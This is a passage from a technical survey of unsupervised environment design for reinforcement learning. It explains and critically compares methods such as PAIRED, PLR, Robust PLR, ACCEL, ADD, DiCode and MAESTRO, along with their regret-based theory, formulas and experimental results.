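Dennis and colleagues' second theorem is about what happens if PAIRED settles down. Let π_P and π_A be the policies of the protagonist and the antagonist, and θ the adversary's choice of level. The theorem makes two assumptions. The three are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. And π_A and θ are *jointly* a best response to π_P, which means that even a simultaneous change by the antagonist and the adversary could not raise the regret. Then π_P is a policy that achieves

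min_{π_P} max_{π_A, θ} [U^θ(π_A) − U^θ(π_P)].

This is Savage's minimax regret rule, since the maximum over π_A is the best return available on each level. The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy also minimises the worst possible loss.

Without the joint assumption, the players can reach an equilibrium in which the protagonist has learned very little. Suppose both students only know how to walk straight towards the goal, and the adversary only builds open rooms. Regret is then zero. If the adversary alone switches to labyrinths, both students fail and regret stays at zero. If the antagonist alone learns to explore, it gains nothing, because walking straight is already the fastest way across an open room. No player can improve alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the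 protagonist is useless in a labyrinth. The antagonist and the adversary could escape it by making both changes together. Their shared reward gives them a reason to coordinate, but PAIRED updates them separately and does not enforce a joint response.

Without the joint assumption, a weaker guarantee still holds. At any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, which would bring the regret to zero, so at equilibrium the regret can't be positive on the adversary's chosen level. Since the adversary chose the level with the most regret, the regret can't be positive on any other level. In the open-room example this guarantee holds but means little, because two equally limited agents satisfy it. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) states that if the antagonist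 and the adversary fail to coordinate, PAIRED minimises regret only with respect to the antagonist's policy.

Dennis and colleagues also tried two versions without a fixed antagonist. One compared the best agent in a population with the population's average, and the other used the better-performing of two agents as the antagonist. Both solved some of the hard test mazes but did worse than the original. The team took this as a sign that coordination matters, though they tested it only in mazes. The theorem also does not establish whether training ever reaches an equilibrium.

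### The 2020 experiments

In the maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a minimax adversary. For the minimax adversary, they removed the antagonist and rewarded the adversary when the protagonist earned low returns. They also tested a minimax version with populations of agents and adversaries. Only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer solvable routes as training went on, and its protagonists learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained with the other methods.

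On the two hardest test mazes, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at Labyrinth and 18% at Maze. Agents trained with the minimax adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation never succeeded. Each method had only 50 attempts per maze, so 40% is 20 successes, and attempts by the same agent aren't independent. The agents had never trained on mazes like these, but the team chose the training settings using a separate set that included a different labyrinth and a different maze. Still, random placement would almost never produce such levels, and the team gave the adversary no information about what a maze looks like.

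The second experiment used a simulated hopper. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, while the minimax adversary did not. Both students received the same extra torques, and the adversary's only input was the time step, so it could not react to a stumble. Dennis and colleagues then tested the hoppers with changed mass and friction, and PAIRED's policy performed better than the minimax policy. This test is slightly stronger than the mazes in one respect, because the adversary had never varied mass or friction during training.

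### Why level-building networks are hard to train

PAIRED has often done worse than its theory suggests. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) traced much of this to the adversary's learning problem. The adversary makes dozens of decisions about a maze but receives only a single reward, after both students have finished. That reward doesn't indicate which blocks made the maze interesting. The adversary also has a lot to explore, with 169 tiles to choose from at every step.

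This approach is fragile, as an early design by Dennis and colleagues shows. Their adversary went through the grid tile by tile and decided whether to put the robot, the goal, a block or nothing on each. The longest routes its students learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design they kept. They suspect that the tile-by-tile adversary mostly built impossible mazes at the start, when its actions were random. Impossible mazes produce no regret, so the adversary would have had nothing to learn from.

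The adversary's reward for a given maze also changes during training, because the protagonist and antagonist are both still learning. A maze that earns the adversary a high reward now will earn none once the protagonist has learned to solve it.

If the antagonist stops improving, the adversary earns no reward for mazes the antagonist can't solve, so the mazes stop getting harder. Dennis and colleagues raised this possibility as a reason to try populations of agents. Mediratta and colleagues found a different failure in a car-racing game, where the adversary draws a closed track by placing 12 control points. The protagonist fell behind early and never caught up. The adversary could then generate regret with very simple tracks, and after about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that the antagonist handled easily,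 even though both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. This result fits poorly with the idea that regret leads to the easiest useful level, because the protagonist failed to learn even from easy tracks.

In the mazes, the usual problem was that the adversary settled on a narrow set of designs, often nearly empty grids. Researchers call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices.

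### Copying the other student

Mediratta and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping a policy's choices spread out, which they gave to the adversary and both students. Another is behaviour cloning between the students. If the antagonist can already drive a track, the protagonist can learn from its example instead of discovering everything by trial and error. Every so many updates, the training adds a penalty to the protagonist's loss:

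loss = ordinary loss + c × D_KL(π_A ‖ π_P)

Here D_KL measures how far the protagonist's action probabilities are from the antagonist's in the same situation, and c sets the strength of the penalty. In two-way cloning, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

The team tested the agents on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits and on 12 mazes. They compared these agents with ones trained using Robust PLR, which stores random levels and trains on those with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also makes small edits to the stored levels.

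| Method | Racing, mean return | Mazes after training with 25 blocks | Mazes after training with 0–60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| with entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| with one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| with two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| with one-way cloning and entropy bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| with two-way cloning and entropy bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |
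| Robust PLR | 531 | 64% | not compared |
| ACCEL | not compared | not compared | 61% |

The entropy bonus accounts for much of the improvement. Cloning is less dependable. Two-way cloning gave the best racing result, but without the bonus it cut the solve rate in the last column by about half. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that cloning can reduce robustness in environments where the protagonist wasn't falling behind. This may be because a protagonist that copies the antagonist well removes the gap that the adversary learns from.

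A different combination performed best in each column, so a developer would have to find the right one for a new environment. The team also picked settings using three of the 20 test tracks and three of the 12 test mazes, which probably inflates the tuned versions' scores a little. In these results, a learned adversary can beat replaying random levels in the racing game and comes fairly close in the mazes.

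Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned adversary with ACCEL's random editor while still measuring regret with two students. In the mazes with 0–60 blocks, students trained this way solved 50%, about the same as with the learned adversary and an entropy bonus. Adding one-way cloning to the random editor matched ACCEL's performance, but this version did not use a network to design the mazes.

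### Steering a diffusion model with regret

Most newer designers avoid training a level-builder from scratch by trial and error. DEGen, from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, is an exception in spirit, pairing a generator with a different estimate of regret. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) start from a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic sample by removing a little noise at a time. They trained it on 10 million random mazes before the agent began training, so it could already produce every kind of maze in that set.

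Regret then steers the generator. At each denoising step, the method, called ADD, nudges the half-finished maze in the direction that raises the agent's estimated regret. In the ideal case, this samples levels with probability

Λ(θ) ∝ u(θ) exp(ω · Regret(π, θ)),

where u is the uniform distribution and ω sets the strength of the steering. With ω = 0 this is domain randomisation. With ω = 5, a level with a regret of 0.8 comes up about 20 times as often as one with a regret of 0.2, but the second still comes up. A very large ω would bring back an adversary that builds only the worst level. The formula is the exact solution when the teacher maximises average regret plus a bonus for variety, so the method has something like the entropy bonus built in.

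To find which changes to a level raise regret, the method needs a regret estimate that it can differentiate with respect to the level. Chung and colleagues train a network called the environment critic to predict the whole range of returns that the current agent would get on a given level. Their regret estimate is the average of the best few predicted returns minus the overall average. This estimate needs no antagonist, but it compares the agent's average return only with the agent's own best returns, so a solvable maze that the agent always fails has an estimated regret of about zero, the same as an impossible maze.

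Chung and colleagues tested agents on 12 mazes after 250 million training steps, with five runs per method. Agents trained with their method solved 85% on average, against 72% for ACCEL. Without regret steering, agents trained with the same generator solved 63%, about the same as with domain randomisation. PAIRED did 8% worse than domain randomisation.

Part of the lead over ACCEL comes from how training is counted. ACCEL uses many steps to score levels without updating the agent. When Chung and colleagues halved their steps to match the number of updates, their result fell to 72%, which tied with ACCEL. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether simulation or learning takes more compute.

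Chung and colleagues also trained a two-legged walker on terrain described by five numbers, such as stair height and the width of gaps. The average return over six test terrains was 149.6, and it was still 127.4 with half the steps. Random terrain was far too hard for a walker early in training, and the steered generator made gentler terrain. In the mazes, it had made the environments harder than random by adding blocks and lengthening routes. The unsteered generator also beat domain randomisation on the walker, which suggests some caution because the two should be identical in theory. Chung and colleagues suspect that the limited set of terrains used to train the generator had skewed it. They also say that their regret estimate has no tight error bound and that nothing guarantees convergence.

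### A teacher that sees the student's scores

PAIRED's adversary never observes the student and can learn about the student's abilities only through its own rewards. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) summarizes the student's policy for the teacher as scores on 10 to 15 fixed evaluation levels. The teacher uses these scores to choose the parameters of the next training level. After training on that level, the student repeats the evaluation.

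The method, called SHED, doesn't use regret. The teacher's reward is the total improvement over the evaluation levels, minus a penalty for uneven improvement:

R = Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) − η · cv

The scores before and after training on the level are pᵢ and pᵢ′, η is a weight, and cv is the standard deviation of the improvements divided by their mean. Improvements of 0.1 on all three levels give a cv of 0, while an improvement of 0.3 on one level and none on the other two gives the same total but a cv of about 1.7. The penalty discourages a teacher from concentrating on one skill, but it also becomes very large whenever the average improvement is close to zero.

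Every decision by this teacher requires a whole stretch of student training, so real experience is scarce. Li and colleagues use a diffusion model here too, but this one generates plausible scores for a student that has trained on a given level. The teacher practises on this synthetic data as well as on real students.

In the SHED experiments, each student trained on only 50 levels. A new student then started from scratch, while the teacher kept what it had learned. By the 50th student, SHED's students scored higher on average on unseen levels than ACCEL's or PAIRED's in a lunar-landing game, on walker terrain and in mazes. The comparison suits SHED's purpose more than ACCEL's, because each student received 1,000 updates, while ACCEL's original experiments used 30,000. SHED's teacher also needed about 2,500 levels to become good. Training the teacher would therefore bring little benefit to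 a developer who wants a single agent, but it might help one who has to train many.

The summary also rests on the assumption that a small change to a level's parameters changes the student's score only slightly. That is reasonable for gravity or wind, but in a grid maze, moving one block can seal off the goal. Li and colleagues warn that their teacher may be inefficient when it has many parameters to set. In their maze experiment, it set only a few general features, such as size and structure, and ChatGPT produced the layouts.

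### Designing the task together with the level

All of these methods change the surroundings but keep the task fixed. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) generate both the surroundings and the task. Their levels are grids of rooms with coloured keys, balls, squares and doors. Each task is a reward machine, a small diagram of stages the agent must pass through. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the agent moves to the second stage when it faces a ball, then earns its reward when it faces a red square.

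Most random combinations of task and level are unsolvable, because a task may require a red door in a level that has no doors. In the main experiment, only 2.7% of random pairs were solvable. The method, ATLAS, uses Robust PLR and ACCEL to store pairs with high estimated regret. The ACCEL version also edits them, for example by moving an object or adding a stage to the task. The designer is therefore a search procedure, not a trained network. It estimates regret by comparing the best return seen so far on a pair with the agent's current estimate of its return.

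Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested the agents on random problems and on 150 hand-designed ones. In one of the hand-designed problems, the agent must face a square, but not the one behind the locked blue door, because unlocking that door makes the task impossible. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost no random problems, and both regret-based versions did far better. Nearly all the stored pairs were solvable by the end of training. A version that began with one room, one object and a one-step task did about as well as those that began with varied random problems, so the edits were enough to build up complexity.

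In a second experiment, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues restricted each random task to objects present in its level, which raised the share of solvable level-task pairs to 83.4%. Domain randomisation then caught up with the regret-based methods, at about 91.6%, while those methods gained only 1 to 3% from the change. A simple rule in the random generator had therefore provided most of the advantage of using regret. Such a rule isn't always available, though, because checking whether a pair is solvable can amount to solving it.

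### Language models that write the environment

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* replaces the parameter settings with programs. In its method, DiCode, the language model Qwen3-235B writes Python code for new levels of Craftax, a game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights its way down through a dungeon. Each program can set the terrain, the player's starting equipment, the strength of monsters and the goal, and can change rules such as how much damage a weapon does.

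DiCode uses the agent's success rate to guide the design of new levels. It starts from an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time, favouring levels with high learnability, p(1−p), where p is the success rate. It skips any level that already has a follow-up the agent can manage. The language model receives a description of the chosen level and the agent's results on both that level and the real game. It first describes a new level in words and then writes the code. A short trial run filters out programs that crash. In one case, the agent was doing well on a level with a ready-made workshop, so the language model wrote a version in which the agent had to find the materials and build the workshop itself.

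Craftax rewards simple actions like eating, and an agent can collect those rewards while ignoring the goal of a generated level. The language model would then treat the level as too hard. DiCode therefore gives a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent return in the real game.

After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 new worlds. The best alternative, ordinary training on fresh random worlds with no teacher, averaged 41.59. The gap was wider on skills that come late in the game. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15%, and defeated two kinds of gnome in 15% and 11% of episodes. No other method defeated either kind in the reported results.

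Further runs separated the ingredients:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Earlier level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model, 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Smaller language model, 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| No information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

Without feedback about the agent, the language model's levels were no better than random worlds, so its general knowledge of games was not enough. Feedback also had little effect when the model could set only goals, which complicates the comparison with other UED methods. Those methods could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but can't give the agent a sword or weaken a monster. Some of DiCode's lead must therefore come from its much richer level space, and the experiment doesn't show how well a simpler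 teacher would do with the same options. The comparison also counts only simulation steps, which leaves out the computation needed to run a large language model.

DiCode has no counterpart to PAIRED's theorem. It aims for a high average in one game and always spends a fifth of its training in that game, so its results give little evidence about performance on the worst solvable level. People still have to write an interface for each new game or simulator, and the model can only rearrange what that simulator supports. DiCode also selects levels by the agent's success rate. If chance decides the outcome of a level, the agent may succeed half the time forever, and DiCode will keep choosing that level even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

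## Can useful environments be found by searching, replaying and editing random ones?

A random level generator takes almost no compute to run, and some of its levels are useful. A teacher can draw random levels, estimate how much the agent could learn from each, and return to the most promising, without training a network to design levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a simple method for doing this, usually called PLR.

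### Replaying the best random levels

Before each episode, PLR decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one, and after the episode it scores the level. In the original version, the score measures how far the agent's returns were from its own predictions. An agent that always solves a level, or never does, can predict its return well, so such levels get low scores, while levels at the edge of its ability get high ones. When the supply of levels is unlimited, PLR keeps a fixed number of them in a level buffer. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score.

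The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

P_S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

P_S depends on the level's rank, where rank 1 is the highest score, and a smaller β favours the top ranks more strongly. P_C depends on staleness, meaning how long the level has gone unused: c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode in which level i last came up. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, balances the two. Here is a buffer of four levels with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3:

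| Level | Score | Rank | P_S | Episodes since last use | P_C | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.48 | 10 | 0.10 | 36.6% |
| B | 0.35 | 2 | 0.24 | 20 | 0.20 | 22.8% |
| C | 0.34 | 3 | 0.16 | 10 | 0.10 | 14.2% |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 0.12 | 60 | 0.60 | 26.4% |

Level D has by far the lowest score but the second-highest chance of replay, because its score is 60 episodes old and came from an earlier version of the agent. The agent may since have learned something that lets it make progress on D, and one replay is enough to find out. Levels B and C have almost the same score, but P_S is 1.5 times as large for B because only the ranking of the scores matters. With β = 0.3, a value used in later maze experiments, A's share of P_S would rise from 48% to 88%.

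Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on the 16 video games from Cobbe and colleagues' benchmark, with 200 training levels per game. Average test returns were 28% higher than with uniform sampling of the same levels, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. Removing either the scores or the staleness from PLR eliminated the gain. In a harder maze task, agents that trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on new levels than agents that trained on uniform samples from all 4 billion or so, though this result comes from only three runs. The replay probabilities gradually shifted from easy levels to hard ones, even though PLR was given no information about difficulty, but this shift began only after the first 4,000 updates. Recent methods such as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still use the same combination of score and staleness.

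### Why learning from fewer levels can help

In the original PLR, the agent learns from every episode, including those on new random levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* proposed a variant, robust PLR, in which the agent learns only from replayed levels. It still plays new levels, but only to give them a score, which is now an estimate of regret. If half of all episodes are replays, the agent learns from half as much experience as in the original PLR.

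Discarding training data sounds wasteful, but there is a theoretical reason for it. The paper describes UED as a game between a student and two teachers, which it calls dual curriculum design. A generator proposes new levels, and a curator chooses among existing ones. PAIRED has a trained generator and no curator, while PLR has a random generator and a curator. Suppose that a curator who always picks the level with the largest regret supplies a share p of the training, and random levels make up the rest. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, then

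largest regret ≤ R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p),

where R* is the smallest value that any policy's largest regret can take, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, the extra term is 1, so the bound promises nothing. With 10% random levels it is 0.2. With none it is zero, and the agent follows the minimax regret rule exactly.

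Random levels do harm here because they reward good average performance. The paper's appendix constructs an example with two special levels and many ordinary ones. Two policies each earn 1 on a different special level and nothing elsewhere. Choosing between them by coin flip gives a maximum regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. Two other policies each earn slightly over 0.5 on a different special level, nothing on the other one, and slightly over 0.25 on every ordinary level. When half the training is random, the agent can settle on a mixture of these last two policies, and its maximum regret rises to almost 0.75.

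Like PAIRED's theorem, this one describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches it. It also assumes a curator that can find the level with the largest regret. The curator in robust PLR can choose only from levels that random search has found, and it has only an estimate of the regret on each.

### Results in mazes and on racing tracks

The maze experiments in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* used at most 25 wall blocks per training maze and ten training runs per method. These are average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 250 million steps:

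| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Mean over eight test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the last row, robust PLR was trained for as many policy updates as ordinary PLR received in 250 million steps. At that point, its lead over ordinary PLR across all the mazes was statistically significant.

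The advantage depended heavily on the random generator. With up to 50 blocks per maze, agents trained by domain randomisation or any of the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes after 500 million steps. The team therefore based its main comparison on 25 blocks, where the methods still differed. PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation in the 50-block setting too, which weakens the original case for it, because Dennis and colleagues had given their adversary 50 blocks and their random baseline only 25.

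For the car-racing experiments, agents trained on random closed tracks and then drove on 20 copies of Formula 1 circuits. Robust PLR had the highest average return on every circuit, or was level with the best method within the margin of error. Three of the circuits show the range:

| Circuit | Domain randomisation | PAIRED | PAIRED with replay | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 461 | 132 | 371 | 588 | 625 |
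| Monaco | 268 | −28 | 256 | 360 | 486 |
| China | 115 | −101 | 7 | 84 | 228 |

Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR with half as many policy updates, so learning from less data helped in this case. On many circuits, its lowest return in ten attempts was also higher than the other methods', and the lowest return matters more for robustness than the average. Its mean return over all the circuits exceeded that of AttentionAgent, then the strongest published agent for this game, though AttentionAgent's result came from a single training run.

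REPAIRED ("PAIRED with replay") uses PAIRED's adversary to propose levels and gives each student its own replay buffer. In theory, it also reaches minimax regret at equilibrium, because both teachers maximise regret. In practice, replay improved PAIRED, but the trained adversary was still a worse source of levels than a random generator.

### When useful levels are very rare

These methods rely on random search to find levels worth replaying. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* gives the example of mazes where the agent needs a key, which are a tiny share of random mazes but may be the hardest to learn. When random search finds none of them, a better way of ranking the other levels won't help. The problem also gets worse as the agent improves, because fewer random levels remain difficult for it.

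Jiang argues that search in a rich design space should reuse structures it has already found. Suppose an interesting wall pattern needs 30 particular cells to be right. A generator that flips a coin for each cell produces the pattern about once in a billion mazes. Now suppose an editor changes one random cell at a time in a 169-cell grid, and the teacher keeps every change that brings the maze closer to the pattern. Even if all 30 cells start out wrong, the editor needs only about 675 changes on average.

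ACCEL, introduced by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds an editing step to robust PLR. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to that level and runs the agent on the result without training. The edited level enters the buffer only if its estimated regret is high enough. In the mazes, ACCEL starts with empty rooms and makes five edits at a time, each of which adds a block, removes one or moves the goal. If an edit seals off the goal, the agent fails as expected, so the level gets a low score and the teacher drops it.

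The method assumes that levels a few edits apart usually have similar regret. The calculation above makes the stronger assumption that every partial step towards the pattern already looks useful. This can fail when a maze needs both a key and a locked door. The door alone can make the maze unsolvable and the key alone adds no challenge, so the teacher has no reason to keep either one before the other is added.

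### One maze through 63 generations

Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through successive edits and tested it on four versions of the agent, saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training updates. All four could solve the maze at generation 27, where the earliest version had the most left to learn. The maze became harder for that version at generations 45 and 53, and by generation 63 only the two latest versions still earned high returns. The harder mazes survived because the easier ones no longer produced any regret; the algorithm had no explicit rule for increasing difficulty.

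Edits can also create variety without adding difficulty. In three mazes edited from a common ancestor, the agent's first view was much the same. In one, it could reach the goal by going up or left, in another the goal was to the left, and in the third a wall blocked the way left. An agent that had memorised one route would have failed in at least one of them.

After 20,000 updates, Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents on 12 mazes, with five runs per method:

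| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Mean over 12 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 45% | 43% | 62% |
| Robust PLR | 55% | 54% | 71% |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 97% | 52% | 88% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 86% | 72% | 90% |

The team used Labyrinth, Maze and one other test maze to choose settings, so the scores on those three may be slightly too high. A harder test used random mazes of 51 by 51 cells, whereas the training mazes were 15 by 15. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of them, robust PLR's agents solved 25%, and agents trained with the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. In mazes of 101 by 101 cells, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%, compared with 4% each for robust PLR and domain randomisation.

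In a shorter experiment, the team replaced the edited levels with an equal number of extra random ones, and the average solve rate fell from 79% to 58%. The gain therefore came from the editing rather than the additional scoring. Training a network to make the edits gave 74%, no better than editing at random.

### Walking over rough terrain

Random search has a harder time in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses terrain that eight parameters describe. On random terrain that is too hard for it, a beginner can get stuck with a policy of standing still, since falling costs 100 points. ACCEL starts with nearly flat ground, and each edit raises or lowers one parameter by a fixed amount. After 30,000 updates, with ten runs per method, the average returns over six kinds of terrain were:

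| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | −6 |
| PAIRED | −3 |
| Domain randomisation | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from the full range of terrain | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 203 |

More than half of ACCEL's lead over robust PLR comes from the easy start. The experiment did not include random training on easy terrain alone, so it can't show how close that baseline would have come to the final result. Gilewicz and colleagues' results with four-legged robots suggest this baseline can be strong.

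On a standard course that mixes all the obstacles, ACCEL's agents averaged 236. An identical agent trained only on that course for a billion steps scored 239, so ACCEL's agents did almost as well despite training for much more varied terrain. Neither reached 300, the usual threshold for solving the course. In a version with five parameters, the team also tested agents on random terrain that combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. ACCEL's agents crossed 12% of these courses, while robust PLR's crossed 1%.

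ACCEL took the idea of evolving terrain from POET, an earlier method that evolves a population of terrains alongside a population of walkers, each specialising in one terrain. ACCEL generated terrain of similar difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps. However, its single generalist had average success between 0% and 12% on six of the hardest settings that POET's specialists had solved. This test was harder than POET's own, because each specialist had faced one fixed course, while ACCEL's agents faced a new random course with the same parameters each time.

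### Keeping the buffer diverse

Editing can fill the buffer with descendants of a single successful level. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues found that the share of the highest-regret levels that came from just ten ancestors was much larger with a buffer of 4,000 levels and no fresh random ones than with a buffer of 10,000 and 10% random draws. Agents trained with the more varied buffer also scored higher. The team doubted that adjusting such settings would be enough in larger design spaces.

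Li and colleagues, in *Generalization through Diversity*, measure the diversity of levels directly. If two levels are nearly the same, training on one makes training on the other largely redundant, however high its regret. Their method, DIPLR, compares what the agent does on each level rather than the levels' parameters, since the same terrain settings can produce very different courses. It records which situations the agent meets and how it acts in them, then calculates the Wasserstein distance between two levels' records, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. A level's diversity is its distance from the nearest other level in the buffer. The replay probability combines a ranking by diversity with a ranking by regret.

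DIPLR beat robust PLR by more than 20% in the mazes, and it also did better on the walker and racing tasks. Using diversity alone, without regret, did at least as well as robust PLR in the mazes and better on walker terrain. This counts against the view that regret is what makes a level worth replaying. However, Li and colleagues did not compare DIPLR with ACCEL. Their algorithm also takes a lot of simulation, because it reruns the agent on every stored level to keep the distances current. Early in training, the diversity measure can miss differences between levels, because a robot that spins in place produces nearly the same record in two very different mazes.

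Diversity can only help the teacher choose among levels it already has. If the generator never produces a maze with a key, DIPLR can't store one. But it would favour such a maze as soon as one appeared, even if the agent's regret on it was modest.

### Cost, stability and reach compared with learned generators

Replay and editing need only one learning agent, while PAIRED trains three networks. In the mazes, 20,000 updates took 327 million steps with robust PLR and 369 million with ACCEL, including the scoring runs, so editing added about 13%. Parker-Holder and colleagues ran each experiment on a single graphics processor.

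These methods are also more stable, because the teacher doesn't need training. A curator can drop a level as soon as its score falls, whereas PAIRED's adversary needs many updates before it stops building the wrong kind of maze. In the maze experiments of *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, both versions of PLR surpassed PAIRED's 3-billion-step performance well before 250 million steps. Mediratta and colleagues' fixes to PAIRED later narrowed this gap in the mazes and closed it in racing.

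Learned generators should be able to produce useful levels that random editing would rarely find. For example, a network that has learned how keys and doors work together could place both at once. So far, though, PAIRED's adversary has rarely learned anything so useful. ACCEL depends on the designer to supply a simple starting level and sensible edits. An empty room is an obvious starting level for a maze, but Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that in hide-and-seek, a level that is easy for the agent may need a fairly complicated layout.

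### When the environment includes an opponent

So far, a level has meant walls, tracks or terrain. If another agent is present, the difficulty of a level also depends on how that agent behaves. An empty arena is dangerous against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder against a defensive one. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate the problem with a table of the student's regret against three opponents on four levels:

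| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that picks the level and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, chooses level 3 and opponent C, where the regret is 0.4. The student's worst case is opponent A on level 1, where the regret is 0.6.

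MAESTRO therefore searches for pairs of opponents and levels. It regularly saves a frozen copy of the student as a future opponent and gives each copy its own level buffer. For each episode, it usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the level with the highest regret, but every other opponent has a small chance of being picked. It then applies robust PLR to that opponent's buffer. The copies are frozen because regret estimates soon go out of date if the opponent is still learning.

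The guarantee covers two-player zero-sum games. At equilibrium, the distribution of levels maximises the student's regret, and the student plays a best response over that distribution to opponents that know the level in advance. If both players can see everything, the student's policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy on every level in the distribution.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in a laser-tag game and in two-car racing. They compared it with six combinations of older methods that chose levels and opponents independently. In tournaments on human-designed levels, MAESTRO's agents had the highest average returns in both games. On average across four laser-tag arenas and three circuits, they also beat specialists that had trained only on the target level for as many updates, although MAESTRO's agents had never seen those levels. In laser tag, the training arenas grew at first while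 the student learned to find its way around. Once stronger opponents joined the population, the arenas shrank again and filled with walls, which forced the players to meet sooner. Samvelyan and colleagues left three kinds of games for future work: cooperative games, games with more than two players, and games where interests only partly conflict, as between drivers on a road.

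## How should an algorithm decide which environments are worth training on?

Replay and editing methods score every level to choose which ones to keep. In theory the score is regret, but calculating regret requires the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown. PLR and ACCEL therefore use proxies computed from the agent's own episodes.

### Two stand-ins for regret

The two most common stand-ins both use the agent's value function V(oₜ), which predicts the discounted return from step t to the end of the episode. Most UED experiments train the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which already learns this function to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

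Positive value loss (PVL) starts from the prediction error at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

This is the reward at step t plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the earlier prediction. The score for an episode of T steps is

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 )

The inner sum adds the errors from step t onwards, and λ, often 0.95, gives later errors less weight. A positive sum means the rest of the episode went better than the agent predicted. The formula replaces negative sums with zero and averages over the episode. PLR's original score takes the absolute value instead, so outcomes worse than predicted count too. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists that version among the possible scores for traffic scenarios.

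Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is closer to the definition of regret:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

R_max, the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, stands in for the best possible return. The prediction V(oₜ) stands in for the agent's usual performance.

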